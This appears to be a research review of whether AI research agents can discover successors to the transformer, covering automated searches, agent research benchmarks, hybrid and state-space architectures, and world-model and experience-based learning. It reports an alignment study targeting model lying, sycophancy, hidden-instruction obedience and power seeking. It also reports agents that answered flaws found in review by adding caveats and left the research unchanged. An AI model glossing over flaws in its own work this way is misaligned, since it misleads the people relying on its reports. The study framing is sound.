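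where the two Δ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet, σ is a curve that flattens out for large values, and "judge" is a language model's rating of qualities such as elegance and novelty. Because of the flattening, a huge improvement earns little more than a moderate one. The system also discards any design whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the network has found a way to see the words it is supposed to predict. That is usually a sensible assumption, but a real breakthrough could trigger the same rule.

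Automated searches can also miss good designs because they test them at small scale. The first round of ASI-ARCH used about 10^17 FLOP per design, roughly a billion times less than the largest training runs of 2025, so a method that does better only at large scale would have failed. Bigger tests would help, and AI companies can afford them. A company with 100,000 chips could repeat the whole ASI-ARCH search in about 12 minutes of computing time, so we can learn little from these experiments about what a search using that many chips would find.

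## Can AI research agents find ideas outside the methods they were built with?

ASI-ARCH and the systems before it searched among designs that people had laid out in advance, using scoring methods that people had chosen. Someone looking for a successor to deep learning has neither advantage and must choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it, and judge whether a disappointing approach deserves more time. AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks using a computer, now often beat people at raising a fixed score. Fewer researchers have tested them on open-ended research, where their results are much weaker.

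### Raising a fixed score

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves programs by repeatedly changing them, and it needs a test that can score every attempt. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. It also sped up part of the code that trains Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by about 1%. If algorithms improve 3× a year, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress.

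The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies a similar search to the agent itself. It keeps a branching archive of coding agents that can rewrite their own code, saving those that do well on programming tests. Their score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The agents improved their tools and working habits, but the language model inside them stayed the same. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that parts of the search process also stayed fixed.

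In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, which lets an AI agent work on training code overnight. The agent edits the code for a small transformer, trains it for a few minutes, keeps the change if the loss falls, and tries again. Karpathy ran it on nanochat for about two days and got some 20 useful changes, which cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, that equals a little over a month of progress. This is a good result for two days of unattended work, but the changes were small refinements to a transformer.

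Companies have reported similar results. Prime Intellect's agents beat its human baseline at training a GPT-2-sized model quickly. Weco's system, which improves the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop, also outperformed human experts.

Anthropic gave its agents the more open-ended problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. Methods are usually judged by how much they close the performance gap between a strong model trained on the weak model's answers and one trained on correct answers. According to the news site Claw Times, nine agents closed 97% of the gap in five days, whereas two Anthropic researchers closed 23% in seven. The agents could propose any training method, but people had chosen the problem and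 the agents received a score for each attempt from an automatic test.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the most detailed comparison of agents' ideas with people's. It covers ten measurable faults in small language models, including lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistakes, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then received a score and started again. The agents were not allowed to copy a stronger model's answers, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

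The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%.

The human ideas came from 28 researchers who had each published on one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to propose a method, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison therefore mainly shows the value of rapid trial and error. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own starting point, which suggests that agents do not need human direction on this kind of problem.

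Most of the agents' methods were close to published ones. Nearly all (98%) of the methods for the tendency to agree with users' mistakes followed the same recipe from a 2023 paper, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference optimization, an established technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues then ran two more agents whose proposals had to pass a novelty rating by a language model. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for one fault and from 42 to 66 for the other, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. The novel methods did at least as well as the ordinary ones on the scored tests, but in a separate behavioral audit one did much better than the ordinary method and the other did worse.

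This is the most direct evidence that agents can move away from the literature when told to. The evidence is limited because another language model judged the novelty, and because every proposal was a way to correct a small existing transformer, which is far from replacing gradient descent.

### Open-ended research

Developers first tried to show that AI could do whole research projects by submitting AI-generated papers for peer review. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its system, The AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The same year, a leading language-research conference accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the start-up Intology, though people had helped with the manuscript and the replies to reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues consider this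 weak evidence. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS reviewed the same papers twice, about half of those accepted would have been rejected the second time, and a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes.

In a stricter test, agents running Opus 4.8 each received the research question behind one of two unpublished conference papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and chips for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble a model's training data. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work.

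*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes agents that reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost all their own technical problems. Their papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the human authors' own early approaches, so a shortage of sensible ideas was not the main problem. The agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small or artificial data, and abandoned it when the results were disappointing. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers found serious flaws in a draft, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same faults.

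Habits like these would be especially damaging in a search for a new paradigm. An agent that drops an idea after one weak result on a small model would miss a successor whose advantage appears only at large scale.

The sample is only two papers, the graders knew that AI had written them, and newer models have since surpassed both of those tested. Newer models still seem to struggle with loosely defined work. In November 2026, Hong tested six models, including the two strongest available, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

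### Measuring research judgment

Researchers often call the missing skill research taste, which the AI Futures Project treats as a driver of takeoff. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the part of it that concerns designing experiments and learning from them. A model decides which experiments to run, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model studies the results. The test has eight unpublished problems, such as choosing data for pretraining, each with a budget of 40 hours on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

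The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' results with 2.3 times less compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. The leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, or 16-fold a year. The quality of their final results, regardless of compute, has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months, and that rate has not increased.

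Jaffe and Sherburn also put their estimate into the AI Futures Model, which raised the probability that improving taste alone would produce accelerating progress from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that the trend continues and that their tasks represent research at the leading companies. The tasks give quick feedback and come with the problem already chosen. Even if both assumptions hold, the result implies a faster takeoff but not a new paradigm.

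Choosing what to work on is harder to measure, since nobody knows in advance which projects will succeed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead compares models' choices with experts'. Experienced researchers rated AI safety proposals, discussed their disagreements and rated them again. Language models then had to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs where the experts had rated one clearly better with strong confidence. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another researcher. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error was about 10 points either way. Two other leading models of the time, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to chance.

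Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026 and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two of them scored near chance and one scored below it. The test has only 92 pairs, too few to rank these models reliably, but large gains in mathematics and programming do not seem to have carried over to this kind of judgment.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 appeared to do little reasoning and could not search the web. The experts also agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, which makes them an uncertain standard. Agreement with experts may even be the wrong goal when looking for a new paradigm, since most of them could reject the best idea. *TasteVal* avoids this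 problem by scoring results, but only for questions that an experiment can settle within days.

### Do agents see options that people miss?

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the literature of four fields of AI research up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and checked how well these matched the papers that people published in 2026. The measure compares features such as the problem, the approach and the research plan, and gives more weight to rare matches. The proposals matched the human papers only 18% as well as human papers matched one another. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not come close to closing the gap.

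To check whether the agents scored low because they had noticed good directions that people overlooked, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that matched no human paper did worst. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers on presentation and fell furthest below them on expected success. The agents tended to find the same problems as people but proposed less promising ways to solve them.

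This counts against the idea that today's models already contain many neglected breakthroughs. It is weaker evidence about the best systems, because at least four of the six models were small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The experts also predicted success without running the experiments, and people trained in today's methods may underrate an approach that departs from those methods.

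Cost is one reason to expect more from superhuman researchers. Human researchers have careers to protect and funders to satisfy, so they may leave unfashionable ideas alone for years. An agent in the alignment study cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher, and developers could assign thousands of agents to ideas that no one would stake a career on. Byrnes expects language models to remain tools in this search, and the agents' tendency to reuse published methods supports that view. But the experiment with the novelty judge suggests that this tendency is partly a default that developers can change. Choosing which unusual ideas deserve an expensive trial looks harder.

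### The argument from mathematics

AI's mathematical results are the best evidence that it can find something people have missed. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to send each point in space to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check the counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it cannot be reversed.

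In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Mathematicians had worked on the conjecture for more than 80 years. The result contradicts any strong claim that a system trained on existing literature can only repeat that literature. Supporters of AI-led research have this kind of discovery in mind, where the answer is short and within reach but people have not found it.

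It can be hard to tell how much of a result comes from the model. An internal OpenAI model produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, a problem the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and a colleague had worked on for a year. According to a post in *anaguma's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, Buckmaster was concerned that OpenAI might have trained the model on drafts the two had entered into its coding tool, Codex. Outsiders cannot settle this without access to the training data. The same doubt would arise if a company's model proposed a learning method resembling unpublished human work.

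The larger difficulty in applying the argument to AI research is that new ideas take much more compute to check. A model can produce thousands of wrong proofs and needs only one correct one, because a computer can check each proof with little compute. The same automatic checks can reward the model during training. A new learning method has no equivalent test. Running it at 10^26 FLOP, the scale of the largest runs of 2025, would occupy 100,000 H100 chips for about 12 days at full speed, and a small trial could give the wrong answer. A company can afford very few failed runs of that size, so it has to know in advance which ideas to back.

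Two things could narrow this difference. If Byrnes's low compute estimate is right, agents could work through unusual learning methods by trial and error, much as they do with proofs. Developers could also train better AI researchers with an AI judge that predicts which research will succeed. Kirgis and colleagues found weak evidence that such a judge is possible, since the agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But both papers under review were poor, so the AI reviewers may reject everything.

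GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, according to *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If this gap between problem-solving and judgment persists, AI could become superhuman at any research problem with a clear test and still depend on people to decide which new paradigm is worth trying.

### What companies say they have found

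The leading companies mostly claim that AI has made their existing work faster. In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page safety document for the model doesn't mention this. Investors are also funding more ambitious work. Claw Times reports that Recursive Superintelligence, which aims to build self-improving AI, raised $500 million from backers including Nvidia.

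The publicly described discoveries by AI research agents so far are faster code, better settings, improved agent software and new methods for correcting a model's behavior. None is a successor to the transformer or to gradient descent. A company whose agents had found one would have strong commercial reasons to keep it secret, so the agents' poor results in open-ended tests are better evidence of what they can find than the lack of an announcement.

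## Which architectures could replace the transformer, and what gains have they shown?

AI agents have not yet found a successor to the transformer, but human researchers have proposed many. Most candidates are neural networks trained by gradient descent, and they differ from the transformer mainly in how they store and use earlier input. Some need less compute to run, so a company can run more copies of the same AI. Others need less compute to train, so the same amount of compute produces a better model. A few can do things that a transformer of the same size cannot. Developers often report these benefits together, although each has different consequences for a takeoff.

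### Why attention becomes expensive

An attention layer computes a query for each token (fragment of text), compares it with a key for every earlier token, and blends the information stored under the best-matching keys. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, from about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens to about 5 billion for 100,000 tokens.

The model also has to keep all the keys and their stored information in memory while it writes. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one full-attention layer in a model with 7 billion weights needs 512 megabytes for a 32,000-token text, or 128 megabytes in a common compressed form. A layer with a fixed-size memory needs about one megabyte for a text of any length. The saving matters most for agents, which may work through hundreds of thousands of tokens. It is small for short texts, and *Kronecker Delta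 Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) reports that fixed-memory designs start to process text faster than full attention at about 8,000 tokens.

Developers can also make attention more efficient instead of replacing it. A sliding window limits each token to the last few thousand tokens, and sparse attention selects a limited number of earlier positions. DeepSeek-V4.1 uses a compressed form of sparse attention, according to the *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026).

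### State-space models

A state-space model replaces the growing store of keys with a fixed-size list of numbers, the state, which it updates at every token:

h_t = α_t · h_(t−1) + γ_t · B_t · x_t

y_t = C_t · h_t

Here x_t is the current input, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. B_t and C_t control what the layer writes to the state and reads from it, and γ_t sets the strength of the new input. The number α_t, between 0 and 1, controls forgetting. If it stays at 0.99, about 37% of a token's contribution is left after 100 more tokens, while at 0.5 almost nothing is left after 10.

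S4, an early design, used the same settings for every input to control what its state kept and forgot. Mamba, from 2023, computes these settings from the current token, so a layer can hold on to a name and quickly drop a filler word. Mamba-2 simplified the calculation to speed up training but lost some quality. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the update more accurate, allowed the state to rotate as well as fade, and did more calculation per step while moving the same amount of data to and from memory.

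The last change makes the model more efficient to run. When Mamba generates text, it does about 2.5 operations for each byte it moves, while an Nvidia H100 chip can do about 295, so most of the chip's computing capacity goes unused. Mamba-3 does up to four times as much calculation per token as Mamba-2 at about the same speed. In one test, reading and then writing 512 tokens took about as long with Mamba-3 as with a small transformer. At 16,384 tokens, the transformer took six to seven times as long, although it was still faster at reading.

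The gain in quality is smaller. With 1.5 billion weights and the same training data, the best version of Mamba-3 averaged 57.6% on a set of language tests, and a transformer averaged 55.4%. Their perplexities were 10.24 and 10.51 (lower is better). Under the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, the transformer would need roughly a third more text to catch up. But the core calculation in this version of Mamba-3 takes about twice as long in training, which would offset some or all of the saving from needing less text.

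Merrill and colleagues, who did not design Mamba, compared Mamba-2 with a transformer at seven sizes on identical data. Mamba-2 was slightly ahead at the three smallest sizes, slightly behind at the next three and clearly behind at 1 billion weights. They used a slightly unusual version of Mamba-2, so the comparison may understate its ability. Even so, Mamba-2's lead over the transformer disappeared with scale, unlike the transformer's lead over the LSTM, which grew.

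A fixed-size state also loses details. Lahoti and colleagues tested how well networks extract facts from web pages. Their transformer scored 48.9, the basic version of Mamba-3 scored 28.5, and a network that mixed Mamba-3 with a few attention layers scored 58.5. The researchers expect developers to use layers like Mamba-3's mainly in such mixtures.

### Modern recurrent networks

RWKV and xLSTM are recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. The original LSTM, also a recurrent network, had to process text one step at a time during training, which left most of a modern chip unused. RWKV and xLSTM use simpler updates that a chip can calculate for a whole passage in parallel. The parallel part of xLSTM also stores its memory in a grid of numbers instead of a single list, so it can hold more.

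Their advantage is again that they need little computing power to run on long texts, but neither design has reached the scale of the largest models. Purely recurrent or state-space language models have stayed below 15 billion weights, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026).

Merrill and colleagues tested two such models, xLSTM 7B and Falcon Mamba, against Olmo 3, a transformer of similar size. On mathematics, xLSTM scored 18.3 and Olmo 3 scored 54.6, but xLSTM had trained on only a third as much text. Falcon Mamba, a pure state-space model, is a closer match because it trained on the same number of tokens as Olmo 3, and it scored 33.7. When the length of a text increased from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, Falcon Mamba's score for finding information in it fell from 68.2 to zero, while Olmo 3's fell from 94.9 to 67.8. The three models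 trained on different data, so the design does not explain all of these gaps.

### Hybrids with attention

A hybrid keeps some attention layers and replaces the others with fixed-memory layers. The most popular replacement, Gated DeltaNet, stores information under keys, as attention does, but in a fixed-size grid. Before it writes new information under a key, it erases part of what it stored under similar keys. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that the fixed-memory layers help build the query and the attention layers do the lookup.

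In the most careful large comparison, Merrill and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 in which Gated DeltaNet replaces three of every four attention layers. It trained at about the same speed per token as the original, but needed 35% fewer tokens to reach the same loss on web text and 49% fewer to reach the same score on a test of general knowledge. Those are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5× and 2×, or roughly five to seven months of algorithmic progress at 3× a year.

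Scaling laws fitted to models with 60 million to 1 billion weights had statistically indistinguishable exponents for the two designs. The hybrid's advantage was a smaller constant on the data term, 83.7 against 94.9, which means it needs about 1.8 times less data when both designs share an exponent of 0.22. This suggests that the gain levels off at less than twofold. The extrapolation is uncertain, and at 10^22 FLOP the margin of error on the difference in loss includes zero.

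Hybrids can also do a task that transformers and recurrent networks probably cannot do on their own. The task is to follow five objects through a series of swaps, as in a shell game, and then look up a fact about the object in first place. Merrill and colleagues proved that a simple hybrid can do this for any number of swaps and facts. A transformer of fixed depth cannot if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, and a recurrent network cannot hold all the facts. Small trained models behaved as predicted.

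A transformer can get around this limit by writing down the positions after each swap, so in practice the new ability may mean shorter reasoning. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) develops that idea without relying on the conjecture. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) is less favorable, showing that adding even an enormous number of fixed-memory layers to a few attention layers brings only a marginal gain. These proofs concern different idealized problems. Merrill and colleagues found that removing the feature that makes swap-tracking possible barely changed how well their hybrid learned ordinary text, so swap-tracking probably doesn't explain its better training efficiency.

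After Merrill and colleagues trained the hybrid with part of Olmo 3's instruction-tuning recipe, it kept its lead on general knowledge but scored 10.1 on a hard mathematics contest where the transformer scored 23.5 at the same stage. They suspect that the recipe suits transformers better. The software for running hybrids was also immature. With the settings needed for accurate answers, Olmo Hybrid ran only half to nine-tenths as fast as the transformer, despite its smaller memory.

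### Which designs companies use

Several Chinese companies have scaled hybrids much further. Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Kimi Linear* that a hybrid built on a refined Gated DeltaNet beat full attention in fair comparisons, including in reinforcement learning. That model, from Moonshot AI, had 48 billion weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes it as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear, with 69 fixed-memory layers and 24 attention layers. A November update, K3.1 Pro, replaced the 24 attention layers with sparse attention, in which each token attends to at most 2,048 earlier positions.

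Kimi (2026) reports that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, released a year earlier. This gain reflects better data and training methods as well as architecture, and is slightly below the usual 3× a year. So the largest trial of a post-transformer design so far stayed close to the trend. Moonshot acknowledged at launch that K3 was weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hybrids are now common among models whose weights anyone can download. Raschka's *attention mechanism distribution* lists 15 that mix attention with DeltaNet-style layers, including Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights, and seven built around Mamba or xLSTM layers, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra with 550 billion. Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss use sliding-window attention in most layers and full attention in a minority. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the designs of their strongest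 models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those are hybrids too.

### Memory that learns while reading

A recurrent network updates its state during use but keeps its weights fixed. Titans, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google introduced at the end of 2024, adds a small neural network as a memory and adjusts that network's weights by gradient descent as the model reads. Surprising text causes a larger adjustment, and old information gradually fades. The same group's Nested Learning, from 2025, extends the idea to a whole model whose parts learn at different speeds, some at every step and others rarely. The group demonstrated it with a model called Hope.

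The distinction from recurrent networks is not sharp, since updating a state can itself be a form of gradient descent, as Lahoti and colleagues note. The claimed advantage of Titans is better recall over very long texts with less computation than full attention, and its developers tested it with up to 760 million weights. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri rebuilt it independently in 2025 because the original code was not public. They found that the memory consistently improved on attention alone, but the complete system did not always beat established methods. Their tests included filling in missing words and forecasting time series, but not large chatbots. No one has publicly shown that this design makes large models cheaper to train.

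### Writing by diffusion

A text diffusion model can write tokens out of order rather than strictly from left to right. During training, the network learns to fill in a random share of the tokens, which are hidden from it. To write, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several rounds, often many at a time. The network is usually still a transformer, so the main change is to the training objective.

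The clearest benefit of diffusion language models is speed. In May 2025, Google reported that its experimental Gemini Diffusion averaged 1,479 tokens a second. It roughly matched a small conventional Gemini model at programming but did worse on science and general reasoning. The same year, Shen Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, and found it comparable to Meta's Llama 3 of the same size. It was also better than GPT-4o at completing poems backward, a task that suits a model with no fixed writing direction. Ant Group later released a version with 100 billion weights.

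Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found in 2025 that diffusion models overtook conventional ones when both had to reuse a limited amount of text many times. Diffusion training hides different words on each pass, so the same text stays useful for longer. This may also help explain why a diffusion model was among the winners of the 2025 BabyLM contest. Diffusion models need more compute to train, so the gain is only in sample efficiency.

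### Small networks that work in loops

The hierarchical reasoning model (HRM), from Sapient Intelligence, attracted a lot of attention in 2025 because it had only 27 million weights and no pretraining on text. It has a slow recurrent part for planning and a fast one for details, and it passes its answer back through the network several times to improve it. Its developers reported a score of about 40% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, after training on roughly 1,000 examples.

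The system scored 32% when ARC Prize tested it on hidden puzzles. ARC Prize then removed parts of it to see which ones mattered. An ordinary transformer of the same size did about as well as the two-part design. Repeatedly correcting answers mattered far more, and going from one pass to two added 13 percentage points. Training on altered copies of each puzzle, with colors changed or grids rotated, also helped a lot. The model had to train on the worked examples of the puzzles it would face, so it could not solve a new puzzle without further training.

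Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung drew a similar conclusion with the tiny recursive model (TRM), which replaced the two parts with a single network of 7 million weights. TRM scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 6% on ARC-AGI-2, using ARC Prize's hidden puzzles. Both models cost very little to train, but each was trained on one kind of puzzle at a time, and neither can hold a conversation or write a program, so a compute-equivalent gain over a language model has no clear meaning. The loop of corrections is most likely to be useful elsewhere, though language models already do something similar when they revise their reasoning before answering.

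| Design | Largest scale | Training | Running | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure state-space and recurrent networks | Under 15 billion weights | About the same as a transformer | Much cheaper on long texts | Some can track changes; all are worse at lookup |
| Hybrids with attention | 2.8 trillion | 1.5 to 2 times fewer tokens at 7 billion | Cheaper on long texts with good software | Combine tracking with lookup |
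| Titans | 760 million | No large-scale saving shown | Cheaper than full attention on long texts | Memory learns while reading |
| Text diffusion | 100 billion | Needs less text but more compute | Faster writing | Fills in text in any order |
| HRM and TRM | 27 million | Very cheap, for one kind of puzzle | Cheap | None outside puzzles |

### Do similar scores mean a shared limit?

One of Byrnes's readers inferred a shared bottleneck from the similar results of RWKV, xLSTM, Mamba and the transformer. The premise that alternatives perform like the transformer is now only partly true, since Olmo Hybrid needed as few as half the tokens of a comparable transformer. Similar scores can also hide large differences in compute. For example, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the same loss, but by Gundlach and colleagues' fitted exponent, the transformer had only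 about 17% less avoidable loss at equal compute.

The designs are also closely related. Lahoti and colleagues describe how Mamba-2 can be rewritten as a simplified form of attention, and DeltaNet derives from the same simplification. Their similar results are therefore weak evidence about designs that nobody has tried.

The argument is stronger if the shared limit comes from the training text. All the language models here learn to predict text written mostly by people, and LLaDA roughly matched Llama 3 with a different objective but similar training material. Merrill and colleagues found no clear difference between architectures in the loss that would remain with unlimited data and weights. We would expect this if the remaining loss is a property of the text, since no change of architecture could then remove it. Millidge's comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 suggests that better data would help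 all these designs.

But prediction loss would not show whether a design learns better from experience, for example by needing fewer attempts to master a new job. Small experiments also do not rule out a design that pulls ahead only at large scale. For Gated DeltaNet hybrids, the evidence points to a gain that stays at about twofold as models grow, because the scaling laws that Merrill and colleagues fitted to small models predicted the loss of the 7-billion-weight hybrid to within 0.3%. Titans, Hope and the recursive models have no comparable measurements at several sizes, so their gains at the scale of today's largest models could be far larger than twofold or could vanish.

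## Which proposals would change how AI systems learn?

Most candidates to replace the transformer still learn by predicting human text, and almost all adjust their weights by gradient descent. Several well-known researchers think the learning itself has to change. Some want AI to learn from video or from its own actions. Others want to replace learned weights with short programs, or to replace gradient descent with a rule more like the brain's. In 2026, investors gave two of these researchers' companies more than $1 billion each, before either had a product.

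### Predicting a summary of the world

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has spent years developing the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A model that generates video has to predict every pixel, including unpredictable details such as how each leaf on a tree will move. A JEPA model predicts only a compressed description of what it isn't shown, and that description can leave out such details.

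During training, a network called the encoder turns the visible part of a video, x, into a list of numbers. A copy of the encoder does the same for the hidden part, y, and a predictor tries to work out the description of y from the description of x. Training reduces

error = |P(E(x)) − Ē(y)|

where E is the encoder, Ē is the copy and P is the predictor. The system could cheat by giving every video the same description, which would bring the error to zero without teaching it anything. Researchers call this collapse. As *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) explains, JEPA reduces the risk by treating the two encoders differently. Training changes E directly, while Ē follows slowly behind as an average of E's past weights.

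The best-known result comes from Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a model with about 1 billion weights. Meta trained it on over a million hours of internet video and then on 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. To control an arm, the model predicts the outcomes of many possible movements and picks the one that brings it closest to a goal image. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review, reports that choosing each movement took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a model that predicts pixels. In laboratories that were new to the model, Meta reported success in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere. This is good evidence that JEPA needs little robot data for simple tasks. But people supplied the intermediate goals, and the tasks were far simpler than general reasoning.

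JEPA's predictions are also too definite. If a ball could roll left or right, a model that must make a single prediction may predict something in between. *VJEPA* (2026) proposes predicting a range of possible futures and their probabilities, though researchers have studied this only in theory and on toy problems. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that preprints from LeCun's circle supported JEPA's training target but showed that current models "stay brittle".

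World models can also use architectures other than JEPA. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) is a transformer that generates images, video and 3D scenes, and its developers say it improves with more training compute, as language models do. Language models may also form world models by themselves. The newsletter Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves and built an internal picture of the board. In a later study, a model gave almost perfect driving directions for New York, but its internal map was full of impossible routes.

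LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old (Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026)). Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has said that world models could take years to reach commercial use. The idea that they will overtake language models at general reasoning is still unproven.

### Learning from an agent's own experience

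David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, want AI to learn mostly from the consequences of its own actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data limits AI because high-quality text is running out and cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. They also argue that relying on human judges limits AI, because judges will not reward a strategy whose value they fail to recognize.

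Silver and Sutton propose "grounded" rewards, which are based on an action's results instead of an expert's prediction of them. An AI language tutor's reward might come from a student's exam results, and a materials-design agent's from the measured strength of its materials. Agents would also learn over months or years, whereas current models usually carry little from one conversation to the next.

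With goals that distant, an agent needs some way to tell which of today's actions helped. Reinforcement learning has a standard method, called temporal-difference learning. The agent keeps an estimate, V(s), of the total future reward it expects from each situation s, and corrects it after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, α sets the size of the correction, and γ reduces the weight of distant rewards. Suppose the agent expects a total of 10, then takes a step that earns nothing but leads to a situation where it expects 12. With γ at 1 and α at 0.1, it raises the earlier estimate to 10.2 without waiting for the final result. Silver and Sutton complain that chatbot developers skipped this method by asking people to judge the answers.

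Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that in 2024 became the first program to reach medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more and learned from a program that checked each one. AlphaZero used no human examples. Both systems had an exact way to score success. Silver and Sutton accept that earlier agents of this kind did not progress from simulations to open-ended problems, but they expect agents that can use computers and observe the real world to do so.

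Experience outside a simulation is slow and expensive to collect, and current methods need a lot of it. A writer for Transformer passed a driving test after 50 hours of practice, or about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles and still make odd mistakes. This comparison overstates the gap, because Waymo had no reason to stop at the minimum and a new driver has already watched the world for 16 years. But the gap is so large that learning entirely from real experience looks impractical without a more efficient algorithm.

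It is unclear how much learning from experience would differ from current methods. In 2025 Silver and Sutton wrote that today's technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", was already a sufficient foundation for it. Developers already reward language models for correct code and proofs, so they could gradually give experience a larger share of training. But Sutton has since called current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and said it needs fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

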